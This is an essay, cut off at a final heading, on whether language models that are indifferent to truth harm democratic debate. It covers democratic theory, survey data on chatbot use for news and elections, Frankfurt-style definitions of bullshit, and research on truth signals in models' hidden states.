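# Do Language Models That Are Indifferent to Truth Damage Democratic Debate?

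## How public debate is supposed to work and where language models enter it

Public debate is the exchange of claims and reasons through which citizens of a democracy make up their minds about shared concerns, such as whom to elect, what to tax, and when to go to war. Until recently, people made nearly all the claims in it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, large language models (programs that produce text) have supplied a growing share. Voters ask them questions, campaigns use them to draft messages, and they generate some of the comments and articles that people read online.

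Some philosophers worry that language models produce text with no regard for whether it is true. A well-known argument holds that talk of this sort harms reasoned debate more than lies do, because a liar has to know the truth in order to hide it, while someone indifferent to the truth can ignore it. Whether these philosophers are right, and whether it matters, depends partly on how the models work and partly on what public debate is for.

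### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its internal numbers, often many billions of them, start out random. In a stage called pre-training, developers have the model predict each next piece in text from books, websites and other sources. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the numbers slightly to make the pieces that actually followed more probable. To write a sentence, the trained model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

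Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. But much of what people write is accurate, so models trained on it pick up some of that accuracy. A model correctly continues "the capital of France is" with "Paris" because its training text does. Models pick up opinions in the same way. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues note in their 2024 review, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, that models that have only been pre-trained reflect a wide range of political views, both conservative and liberal.

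Such a model continues text, which doesn't always mean answering a question. Given a question about property tax, it may well produce more questions, as if the text were a web form. Developers therefore train it further on examples of helpful conversation and adjust it to produce answers people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The result is an assistant, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, mostly called a "chatbot" in surveys and newspapers. Many assistants can also search the web, so their answers don't have to rely only on the training text.

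The further training changes how a model handles politics. Multiple-choice tests placed some 2024 assistants on the progressive and libertarian side, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that such tests do not allow a balanced reply. When asked about candidates or policies in ordinary use, the same assistants mostly gave even-handed answers.

### What democracy asks citizens to know

Plato thought that ruling takes knowledge, that most citizens lack it, and that philosophers should therefore rule. Defenders of democracy reject his conclusion but disagree about how much of his reasoning to accept. In *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, Coeckelbergh (2025) places modern theories between the extremes of rule by those who know and a bare voting procedure that requires no knowledge from anyone.

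In the economist Joseph Schumpeter's minimalist theory, democracy is little more than a procedure for choosing leaders. Rival elites compete, citizens choose among them, and the winners govern. Minimalists think it is unrealistic to ask more of voters, and unwise given how little voters know.

Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen ask much more. In a deliberative democracy, political decisions are legitimate when they rest on a public exchange of reasons among citizens. People still vote at the end, but winning the vote isn't enough to make a decision legitimate if the majority never had to justify it to the minority. Citizens therefore need to know something about the issue and be willing to give reasons, listen to other people's and sometimes change their minds.

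Epistemic democrats think democracy is justified partly by its tendency to reach good or correct decisions, and Hélène Landemore argues that including many people makes decisions more intelligent. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 suggests one way this could work. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, each has a 55% chance of getting it right, and their errors are independent. The majority will then be right more than 99.9% of the time. This result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all 1,001 people copied their answer from a single source that is right 55% of the time, the majority would also be right only 55% of the time. Voters' errors could become less independent in this way if half a country gets its answers from a handful of AI assistants.

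David Estlund, another epistemic democrat, relies less on arithmetic of this kind. Under his "epistemic proceduralism", a law has authority because it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance and that all reasonable citizens could accept, so a particular law can be mistaken and still be binding. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2022) stresses the role of discussion in Estlund's account. Deliberative and epistemic theories of democracy overlap a good deal, since discussion is one of the more plausible ways to reach correct decisions.

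### A vote on a local tax

In a hypothetical town, the council wants to charge each household $90 a year for ten years to replace the water pipes. Residents vote on the levy and the council seats on the same day. In the last weeks before the vote, a false rumour spreads that the charge would be $900 a year.

A minimalist about democracy would not be greatly alarmed, because on this view voters need to know who is standing and to be able to vote the council out. A strict follower of Schumpeter would have left the decision on the levy to the council. A minimalist would count as damage anything that stops the vote from working as a choice between rivals, such as a false report about which candidates backed the levy or a wrong date for the election.

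A deliberative democrat would look at how the town argued. The rumour does damage because people who believe it are no longer discussing the same levy as their neighbours. But there could also be damage without any falsehood. Suppose the levy's supporters sent each household whichever reason was most likely to persuade it, such as children's health for parents and house prices for owners, and never had to defend these reasons in front of everyone. Even if the levy passed and was a good idea, the town would not have reasoned its way to that decision.

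An epistemic democrat would ask whether the town became more or less likely to decide well. The damage is serious if the old pipes leach lead and the rumour sinks the levy, but it may be slight for this vote if a rival rumour puts the charge at $9 and the two errors roughly cancel out.

These standards can conflict. Suppose every household asks an assistant about the levy, gets an accurate summary, and votes without discussing it with anyone. The town has probably made a better decision, but something is lost by the deliberative standard because residents never had to answer one another's reasons. So a study showing that assistants teach people facts should reassure epistemic democrats, but it leaves much of the deliberative democrats' worry unaddressed.

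Even the minimalist has some reason for concern. Coeckelbergh argues in the 2022 paper that every theory of democracy, including those that ask citizens only to vote, assumes that citizens have some control over how they form their political beliefs. If someone manipulates those beliefs, the vote no longer expresses the voter's own choice. This argument seems right about outright manipulation, but it is weaker when applied to ordinary error, which Schumpeter took for granted.

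### Adviser, persuader, writer

A language model can enter the town's argument in three roles, one of which is as a private adviser to a citizen. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spends hours going through his ballot for the November 2026 midterm elections with ChatGPT, which compares the candidates against principles he lays out. Other voters told NPR they use chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage, and a water levy would often get little coverage too.

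The advice can be direct. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election.

Someone with a cause can also use a model to persuade people. Supporters of the levy might set up a chatbot to message residents and argue with them one at a time, and the campaign rather than the resident would then choose the aim of the conversation. Campaigns have already used language models to answer voters' questions and send them personalised messages, as Coeckelbergh notes in the 2025 paper. Summerfield and colleagues compare this kind of persuasion to doorstep canvassing, which can have a lasting effect on attitudes, and expect that models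 could do something similar on a far larger scale.

Finally, a model can write text that other people read, such as letters to the council, posts in a neighbourhood group, or an article on a local news site. Readers often cannot tell that a program wrote it, and the volume of such text is also a possible problem. The AI summary at the top of a search results page falls between adviser and writer, because it answers one person's question but also reaches people who never set out to consult a model.

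Each role needs its own evidence. Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is by instructing it to argue for the levy and counting how many people change their minds. To learn what happens when a resident asks an assistant what the levy would cost, with no campaign involved, they would have to check whether the resident came away with more accurate beliefs and whether the answer leaned towards what the resident seemed to want to hear. Good results on both counts would still leave open whether hundreds of machine-written letters mislead the council about what the town thinks. The roles also differ in how likely a false claim is to be corrected, because neighbours can reply to a public letter but don't see a private conversation.

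### How many people use assistants for news and politics

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February. Around four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, and 13% used them to get news.

AI use has grown fast in other countries too. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, summarises surveys by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In the six countries with figures for earlier years, 51% of respondents now use an AI system such as ChatGPT every week. The share who had used one to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026.

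News remains a much smaller use, at 9% in those six countries, though that is three times the 2024 figure. A larger survey by the Reuters Institute (2026) covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call them their main source. Among the youngest respondents, 17% used them this way, compared with 5% of the oldest.

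Whether more Americans are getting news from chatbots depends on how the survey asks. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults in an August Pew survey get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported from the Reuters Institute's data that use for news was not rising in the US or the UK. The Reuters Institute counts weekly use, so its figure could leave out someone who asks a chatbot about the news once a month, while Pew's could include them.

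The figures for elections are smaller still, and they also depend on how the question is worded. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in mid-October, about three weeks before the midterms, 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about them. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll in which 15% of registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so as many as 44% use them for this at least occasionally. That 44% would presumably include someone who once asked a chatbot what a tariff is but never looked up a candidate.

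*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on a local news site in New York State, breaks down Pew's October figure. Of the 427 respondents who used chatbots for the elections, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. Those seeking suggestions make up about 3% of U.S. adults, which could matter in a close race, but most adults are not asking chatbots how to vote. Among Verasight's respondents, 63% were not comfortable using one to pick a candidate.

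Far more people come across a model's text without looking for it. Six in ten US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read AI summaries in search results, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% see them at least sometimes. Many of these summaries must be about recipes or football scores, and Google turns them off for some searches about breaking news. Even so, a resident who searches for the levy by name may read a model's account of it before any journalist's.

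Simon reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers, although only 21% of respondents gave more reliable information as a reason for using AI, compared with 64% who chose speed and ease. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they run into inaccurate information there at least sometimes. In the Reuters Institute survey, a third of those who use chatbots for news also ask them to judge how reliable a news source is. A mistake in that kind of answer can do more harm than a single wrong fact, since it may turn a reader away from a newspaper that reported the levy correctly.

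## What it means to speak without caring about the truth

Someone who gives a neighbour a wrong answer about the levy may have made a mistake, told a lie, or never cared whether the answer was right. Philosophers began drawing these distinctions for human speakers, long before chatbots. A speaker is indifferent to truth when what they claim does not depend on whether it is true. Philosophers have argued for about forty years over what kind of dependence matters, and some think dependence is the wrong thing to look for.

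### Frankfurt's account and its four conditions

Such talk is usually called "bullshit", after Harry Frankfurt's *On bullshit* (1988), an essay first published in 1986. In its best-known example, an orator gives a Fourth of July speech about "our great and blessed country" and its founders' divine guidance. He is trying to convince the crowd that he is a patriot, not to give them false beliefs about American history. The speech serves that purpose whether or not the founders had divine guidance.

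Frankfurt notes that most people see the falsity of a statement as at least a weak reason not to make it. The rare person who lies for pleasure sees it as a reason to make it, while the orator sees it as no reason either way.

The speech may still be true, and the orator may have written it carefully. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is wrong only in how it was made. People in advertising and politics craft bullshit carefully, using polls, market research and psychological testing to get every word right.

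Fisher (2024) reports a summary by the philosopher Andreas Stokke that breaks this account into four conditions:

1. The speaker is indifferent to whether what she says is true or false.
2. She is indifferent to what her audience believes.
3. She intends to deceive the audience into thinking that she is not speaking in this way.
4. Speaking in this way is incompatible with lying.

Critics have offered counterexamples to all four, and Frankfurt himself gave up the last one. About two decades after the essay, he wrote that advertisers generally choose their words without caring what the truth is, but may also know that the product is bad, in which case they are lying as well. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) similarly changes the example of the orator so that she is lying. She tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree only to look patriotic, although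 her own research has convinced her that it is false.

Advertisers are also a problem for the second condition, since they presumably want customers to believe the advertisement. In another of Stokke and Fallis's cases, Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella, so she tells him that it always rains in Chicago at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. Louise cares what Tom believes, so anyone who thinks she is also indifferent to truth has to reject the second condition.

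The third condition requires concealment, but some speakers hardly bother with it. Tim Kenyon and Jennifer Saul, writing about Donald Trump and Boris Johnson, call this "bald-faced bullshit". Dropping the condition also makes it easier to apply the idea to a machine that may have no intentions.

Thomas Carson objects to the first condition, which is central to the account, with an example that *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova, 2024) retells. An anti-abortion politician is asked whether she would nominate Supreme Court justices who support Roe v. Wade. She praises the Court and promises to choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. She takes care to say nothing false, yet Carson counts her answer as bullshit because it avoids the question. Other philosophers don't share his intuition. Her answer may well be bullshit, but that doesn't make her indifferent to the truth of what she says.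 She is evading the question, which can also harm a debate.

### Five residents, one sentence

Suppose five people in the town say, "This tax will cost the town jobs."

A café owner says a tax in her town will cause job losses because she read about job losses in another town and didn't notice that the tax there was ten times as large. She has made an honest error, and she would stop repeating the claim if someone showed her the figures.

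Suppose a landlord has read the council's estimate that no employer will cut staff because of the levy, and he believes it. If he tells people that employers will cut staff, hoping to defeat the levy, he is lying.

A retired accountant knows that replacing the town's pipes will employ thirty people and end the jobs of two who repair leaks. He tells his neighbours only about the two lost jobs, expecting them to conclude that the town will end up with less work. Misleading people with a true statement in this way is called paltering. On the standard view, as van Elswyk explains in *Deceiving without answering*, a liar says something she disbelieves, while someone who merely misleads conveys something she disbelieves without saying it. The accountant needs to know the facts to choose a true statement that will mislead.

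A spokeswoman for local businesses opposes a levy because her members do, and she leaves the case for it to its supporters. But before arguing that it would lead to job cuts, she asked the members, and several told her they would cut staff. If they had said otherwise, she would have used a different argument.

Finally, a council candidate says it because the line got applause at a meeting. He is the kind of speaker Frankfurt had in mind, since he has never looked into the question and would say the same thing even if he thought the levy would create jobs.

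Stokke and Fallis offer a test that helps to separate these speakers. Take a claim *p* and a speaker's reasons *R* for making it. The truth does not guide the speaker if both of these hold:

- if she believed *p* was true, she would say *p* for reasons *R*;
- if she believed *p* was false, she would still say *p* for the same reasons *R*.

The candidate meets both conditions, with applause as his reason. The café owner and the spokeswoman don't, because they would drop the sentence if they thought it was false. The accountant doesn't either, provided he really avoids outright falsehoods.

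The landlord is harder to classify. He wants to defeat the levy, and he would have said the same sentence for the same reason if he had believed it. By this test he is both lying and indifferent to truth, as Louise is. Stokke and Fallis contrast her with Jerry, who declines a dinner invitation by falsely saying he is having dinner with his mother. They suggest that if he really had been seeing his mother, he would have said so because it was true. In earlier work they didn't count Louise as indifferent either, because she wants the listener to accept a particular answer to a question, whereas the orator isn't interested in answering any question. They put forward the newer view tentatively.

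If being indifferent to truth means being willing to say something whether it is true or false, many political liars are also indifferent, because a campaigner with a fixed aim will often use a line either way. These liars still differ from a candidate who has formed no view about the facts, but lying and indifference to truth would then overlap much more than Frankfurt allowed in his original essay.

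Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, proposes instead that liars assert falsehoods while bullshitters insinuate them. In one example, Winnie and Edwina are on an advertising team that makes a commercial suggesting that scientists have approved an unproven weight-loss pill. Winnie knows that they haven't. Edwina works hard on every word and image but has never wondered whether they have. Both insinuate something false, but only Edwina is indifferent to whether it is true. Insinuation is a way of conveying a message, and people can do it whether or not they know the facts.

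### A lucky rumour, a barrister and a gut feeling

Suppose a candidate reposts a rumour that her rival owes money to the pipe contractor. She doesn't know or want to know where it started, and it turns out to be true. She was still indifferent to the truth, because she would have posted the rumour even if it were false. Voters learned something accurate about her rival only by luck.

When a barrister argues in court that the levy will lead to job losses, nobody there takes her to be vouching for the claim. She may seem just as indifferent to the truth, because she would have argued the opposite if the other side had hired her, but the judge knows her role, her opponent gets to reply, and professional rules generally forbid her to mislead the court knowingly. Frankfurt makes a related point about bull sessions, in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex and everyone understands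 that they aren't committed to them. The same understanding excuses a devil's advocate who has announced the role and an actor reading a script. Moberger argues in *Bullshit, Pseudoscience and Pseudophilosophy* (2020) that the actor isn't asserting anything. The barrister loses this excuse if she repeats her argument on local radio as her own opinion.

People who never check their beliefs are a more serious problem for the definition. A resident may be certain that the levy will lead to job losses because she feels it in her gut. She means what she says and would stop saying it if she changed her mind, so she passes Stokke and Fallis's test. Moberger, whose main example is sincere astrologers, would still call her claim bullshit, because a person can care about the truth without taking any care to get it right. *Epistemic Insouciance* (Cassam, 2018) describes a related vice, a casual lack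 of concern about whether one's beliefs have any basis in reality.

Moberger's view needs some limit, since nobody checks everything. A reader who repeats a false story from a normally reliable newspaper has done nothing wrong. Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* separates the product from the activity, so in this case the reader passes on bullshit without bullshitting.

### Rival definitions

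Several philosophers would centre the definition on evidence. In *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, Briciu (2021) defines bullshit as carelessness about the evidence for what one contributes to a conversation. This builds on Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not say what they lack adequate evidence for. How much evidence is adequate depends on the subject and the setting. The definition covers the resident with the gut feeling and Stokke's character Lisa, who is so excited about a fishing trip that she calls the fishing "outstanding" without knowing anything about the lake.

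Cova objects that definitions based on careless inquiry count too many people as bullshitters. In Cova's example, John trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. He ends up spouting bullshit if a documentary reports that homeopathy cures cancer, but not if it reports that homeopathy doesn't work, even though he has been equally careful in both cases.

Stokke and Fallis's earlier account is based on inquiry, the shared project of finding out how things are. On this view, a bullshitter doesn't care whether her answer to the question under discussion is true or false. This definition covers Carson's evasive politician. It also covers Cova's example of Bob, who has a medical condition and is so tired of people asking how he feels that he says "fine" without thinking, though it seems harsh to call him a bullshitter.

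According to Fisher, Kenyon and Saul define bullshitting as speaking with too little concern for the audience. This definition fits a politician who barely hides his indifference to the truth, but a speaker can disregard an audience in many ways that have nothing to do with truth.

G. A. Cohen treated bullshit as a quality of the text. He objected to writing so obscure that nobody could make it clear, and he took his examples from French Marxist philosophy, some of it by people he considered honest thinkers. Under his proposed test, a statement is unclear beyond repair if adding or removing a "not" makes it no more or less plausible. Briciu replies that only outright nonsense meets this standard. In *Further into Bullshit*, Cohen presents his kind of bullshit as different from Frankfurt's, so the two accounts need not compete.

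Cova goes further than Cohen and argues that even clear, true statements can be bullshit. One example is a menu that calls fish and potatoes a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". The writer made sure that the name matched the dish, so the problem can't be indifference to truth. Cova defines bullshit as a claim that seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry but that a minimally competent person would find much less interesting on closer inspection. "The levy is an investment in our shared future" might qualify, since one could say it of almost any public spending.

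This approach has the practical advantage of covering sentences from random text generators and language models. Cova points out that such sentences can be bullshit, which is hard to explain if bullshit requires a speaker with the wrong attitude. But the approach can't distinguish between the five residents, because they all said the same sentence about the same tax. Cova accepts that the activity of bullshitting needs its own account, and gives the example of a public figure who correctly condemns wrongdoing, but only to look good.

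Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, classifies examples of bullshit and asks why speakers get away with it. People normally hold speakers responsible for what they say, which pushes speakers to care about truth. Bullshitters escape that responsibility because listeners tolerate them, which can be due to the context, the wording or the speaker's social position. Frankfurt had noticed that people forgive bullshit more readily than lies, but left the explanation "as an exercise for the reader". In the town, a candidate at a rally might get away with the line about jobs, while the council's finance officer would have to produce figures.

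### Motives and truth-tracking

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing motive with truth-tracking. The question about motive is whether the speaker's reasons for making a claim would change if she thought it was false. Truth-tracking is the degree to which a speaker's claims vary with the facts, whatever her motives. Stokke and Fallis's test concerns only motive, because it varies what the speaker believes and holds the facts fixed.

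A speaker can also be right most of the time without tracking the truth. Suppose that 80 out of 100 proposed taxes would cost jobs. One councillor says that every tax will cost jobs, and he is right 80 times. Another says this about 64 of the 80 harmful taxes and 4 of the 20 harmless ones. She is also right 80 times, if we count her silence on the other 16 harmless taxes as correct. But she predicts job losses for 80% of the harmful taxes and only 20% of the harmless ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. The first councillor's gap is zero because he says the same thing about every tax. In a town where most taxes were harmless, he would usually be wrong.

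The resident with the gut feeling cares about the truth, yet her claims may follow the facts as poorly as those of the candidate who wants applause. Conversely, Cova describes a scientist who cares more about winning a Nobel Prize than about truth, but who checks his evidence scrupulously because he knows his theories have to be true to win it. His claims therefore follow the facts. The candidate might be as careful in front of an audience that knew the figures and booed mistakes.

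The two questions also call for different evidence. A voter judging the candidate's motive would have to work out what he would have said if he had believed something else, which he may not know himself. She could judge how well his claims track the truth by comparing a long run of them with what happened, without knowing what he wanted or whether he wanted anything.

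## Whether a language model can be indifferent to truth

The council candidate could have found out whether the levy would lead to job losses, and he didn't bother. A language model may be unable to care about anything, so it is less clear what it means to call one indifferent to truth. Commentators were already making this accusation in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow, contains the version that philosophers mostly argue about.

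### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to the word "hallucination", which AI companies use for confident but false output, because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes sees something that isn't there. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of their argument published in Scientific American, they write that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world and is bullshitting even when its sentences are true.

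They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, then it has no intention of telling the truth. If it does have intentions, the most likely one, given how its developers built it, is to produce convincing humanlike text. Either way, they conclude, it is indifferent to whether its text is true. They accept that a model trained on mostly accurate text will be right more often than chance. But human bullshitters also get plenty right, since some truth makes the rest more convincing.

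*Output first* (Wyatt, 2026) describes a distinction between "hard" and "soft" bullshit. Bullshit is hard if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about her agenda, and soft if she is merely indifferent to the truth of what she says. For example, a candidate produces hard bullshit when he talks about a levy to make the crowd think he has studied it. Soft bullshit includes chatter from someone who only wants to fill a silence and doesn't mind if people notice.

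Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. They are more tentative about hard bullshit, which requires something like an intention to mislead. They argue that developers designed the program to sound like an ordinary conversation partner, and that one can treat this function as a sort of intention. This argument seems weaker now that assistants routinely describe themselves as AI programs, although an assistant can still give the false impression that it has looked something up.

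The argument that language models produce soft bullshit also has a gap. A railway departure board has no intention of telling the truth, yet nobody thinks it is bullshitting, because the signalling system ties its display to where the trains are. Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider a rock, which can't care about anything either, and reply that a rock doesn't produce text that looks like conversation. The board does produce text, though not conversation, and it isn't bullshitting because that text is connected to the trains. So the lack of an intention to tell the truth isn't enough to show whether a model is bullshitting. We also need an account of how its text is connected to the facts.

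### Can something without a mind say anything?

A more basic worry, which Fisher states most clearly, is that a model can't be indifferent to what it says if it never says anything. On the standard view, a speaker says something only if she has the right kind of intention. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" aren't greeting anyone. If a model has no intentions, calling it a bullshitter is a category error, which *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* compares to calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output.

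*The Deep Illusion*, an article in the journal AI and Ethics, makes the same objection and then sets it aside to see what follows. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”*, by the same author, argues that Frankfurt had in mind people with beliefs, which ChatGPT lacks, but that if the label applies to any model, it fits the Chinese model DeepSeek better. He gave both programs the same prompts several times. When he asked what happened to Gaul after Rome conquered Julius Caesar, ChatGPT tended to point out that Caesar was Roman, while DeepSeek accepted the premise and described Gaul's integration. When he corrected a date, ChatGPT more often carried the correction through the rest of its answer, while DeepSeek often acknowledged it but kept using the wrong date.

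He didn't turn these trials into a scored benchmark, and both companies have since released newer models, so the ranking means little today. But the comparison is a problem for the category-error objection. In his view neither program had beliefs, yet they differed in a way that would matter to a resident asking about the levy. The objection may be right about the word and still not explain that difference.

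Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots don't hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong model for understanding their errors.

Others keep the word "bullshit" but define it without requiring a mind. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), any process that rewards assertions for seeming convincing, regardless of their accuracy, produces "bullshit without bullshitter". This answers the category-error objection fairly well, but it makes the charge depend on what developers reward. A developer who rewarded only correct answers would escape the charge, even though the resulting model would have no more of a mind.

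The linguist Mark Liberman suggests "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy" in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. This could mean that the people around the model are the ones who are indifferent to truth. A candidate who has ChatGPT write his speech and never checks it is as indifferent as he was when he wrote his own. This reading works well for campaigns and for people who post machine-written articles, but less well when a resident asks an assistant a question in private, because she cares whether the answer is true and nobody at the company chose what the assistant told her.

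David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) want to judge the output and leave the process aside. Wyatt reports three reasons they give:

- Developers train some models further for correctness, and these models appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.
- A human bullshitter could have cared about the truth, whereas it is doubtful that a model could, so the comparison makes models seem more human than they are.
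- On the account given by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, everything a model produces is bullshit, including its accurate and useful answers.

Wyatt illustrates the last reason with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper as a tough referee would and finds real flaws in it. Wyatt would call only the first answer bullshit. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does nothing to further the inquiry's aims.

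This definition is a sensible way to sort useful answers from useless ones, but it doesn't distinguish indifference to truth from honest error, because an honest mistake can be just as useless as a careless remark. It would count the café owner who misread the story about another town's tax as producing bullshit, whether or not she would correct herself.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks that Fisher, Gunkel and Coghlan all fail to answer Hicks, Humphries and Slater fully on their own terms. He challenges Hicks, Humphries and Slater's claim about what ChatGPT is for, using the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 account, which holds that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. By this standard, sounding human is probably one function of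 an assistant. If developers also keep the versions that answer correctly, and customers pay for them partly for that reason, then answering correctly is a function too. In that case, inferring a model's aim from its design, as the second half of the Glasgow argument does, suggests that the model aims both to sound human and to answer correctly.

### John Major and the pond

Fisher's own solution doesn't refer to mental states. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as making a claim in response to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether the claim is true. A request for a short story doesn't count, because the user isn't asking for facts. A model bullshits in this sense by default, when it simply generates one likely word after another, but it need not if its developers build in some way of checking claims.

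In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT placed it in the summer of 1992, at a garden party or something similar, and described photographers capturing Major as he climbed out soaked and smiling. It added that the public had found him more relatable afterwards. In November she gave it the same prompt, and it answered that there was no record of such an incident and that she might be misremembering.

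ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have begun checking its answers, but she adds in a footnote that this is probably wrong, because other users were still getting false accounts from the same or similar prompts. The difference could also be due to chance, since models choose their words partly at random and she reports only one answer from each month. The example shows that the same product could give both kinds of answer, but it is poor evidence that anyone had fixed the problem.

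The checks Fisher has in mind could come after or before a program drafts its answer. The program might compare a draft with reference texts and remove or flag whatever doesn't match before the user sees it. Or it might detect a factual question at the start and look up the answer. One early example let ChatGPT pass a question, such as the distance between two cities, to the calculating program Wolfram Alpha and build its reply around the result, though the hand-over sometimes failed. On Fisher's definition, an assistant with web search may be bullshitting when it answers from its training alone and not when it looks something up.

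Her standard is lenient, because a checked answer can meet it even if the answer is false or the source is bad. That seems right for honest error, but it is hard to decide what counts as having assessed a claim. Hicks, Humphries and Slater suspect that a model connected to a database merely uses it to make its text more convincing. An assistant could run a search on the levy, cite the council's website, and give the same figure it would have given without searching. It would be better to require that the result of the check can change the answer. Researchers could test this by altering the figure on the page and seeing whether the assistant's answer changes with it.

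### What a model's internal numbers reveal

Fisher assumes that plain word-by-word generation involves no assessment of truth, which is partly an empirical question. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can collect the hidden states for statements they know to be true or false and look for a pattern that separates the two groups.

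*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites a growing body of work showing that a simple linear formula, applied to a language model's hidden states, can be used to identify whether a statement is true. Its own tests on small models confirm that this signal is real but limited, and that its structure depends on how many of the relevant facts the model can produce. It also reports an earlier finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that a formula fitted to affirmative statements fails on negated ones, so the signal doesn't mark truth in the same way for every statement.

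*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's internal signal of truth is reliable mainly when the model only has to recall a fact, and fails when the model must work out intermediate results to judge a statement. A model might therefore have a usable signal for a claim about who the mayor is, but not for a claim that ten annual payments of $90 would cover a new pipe network.

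These signals may contain information about the truth that a model doesn't use when it answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to fifty sample questions, then used this average to score new answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the answer with the best score was correct 72% to 81% of the time, while the answer the model rated most probable was correct only 29% to 40% of the time.

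The gap was much smaller when the two methods were used to judge single answers. A common measure is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The hidden states scored 0.69 and the model's own probabilities 0.58. The paper's new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggests that the researchers no longer think the model has much unused knowledge.

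Other recent tests support the same conclusion. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on three categories of question, and their accuracy ranged from 62.2% in the easiest to 19.5% in the hardest. These figures don't apply to popular assistants, which use much stronger models. Once the researchers knew a question's category, reading the models' hidden states improved their predictions of which answers would be correct by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise. The hidden states did encode whether a model was about to decline a question or make something up. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, so the hidden states must contain it, whereas correctness also depends on the world.

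*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) ran a harder test on the models Qwen and Llama, measuring how much hidden states add to everything that can be learned from the output. The gain on the same 0.5-to-1 scale was real but small, about 0.03 and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions and under 0.005 on a task about whether an identifier exists in a database. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a solution's length and the probabilities of its words already help to predict errors. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to these signals across different questions once the author accounted for difficulty, but they still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

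These results mostly suggest that much of a model's estimate of the truth is already visible in the probabilities it gives to its words. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 2023, the model was well calibrated after pre-training, meaning that answers to which it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. A model whose probabilities closely match its accuracy has plenty of information about when it is likely to be wrong, but whether its answers use that information is still an open question.

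### Why models guess

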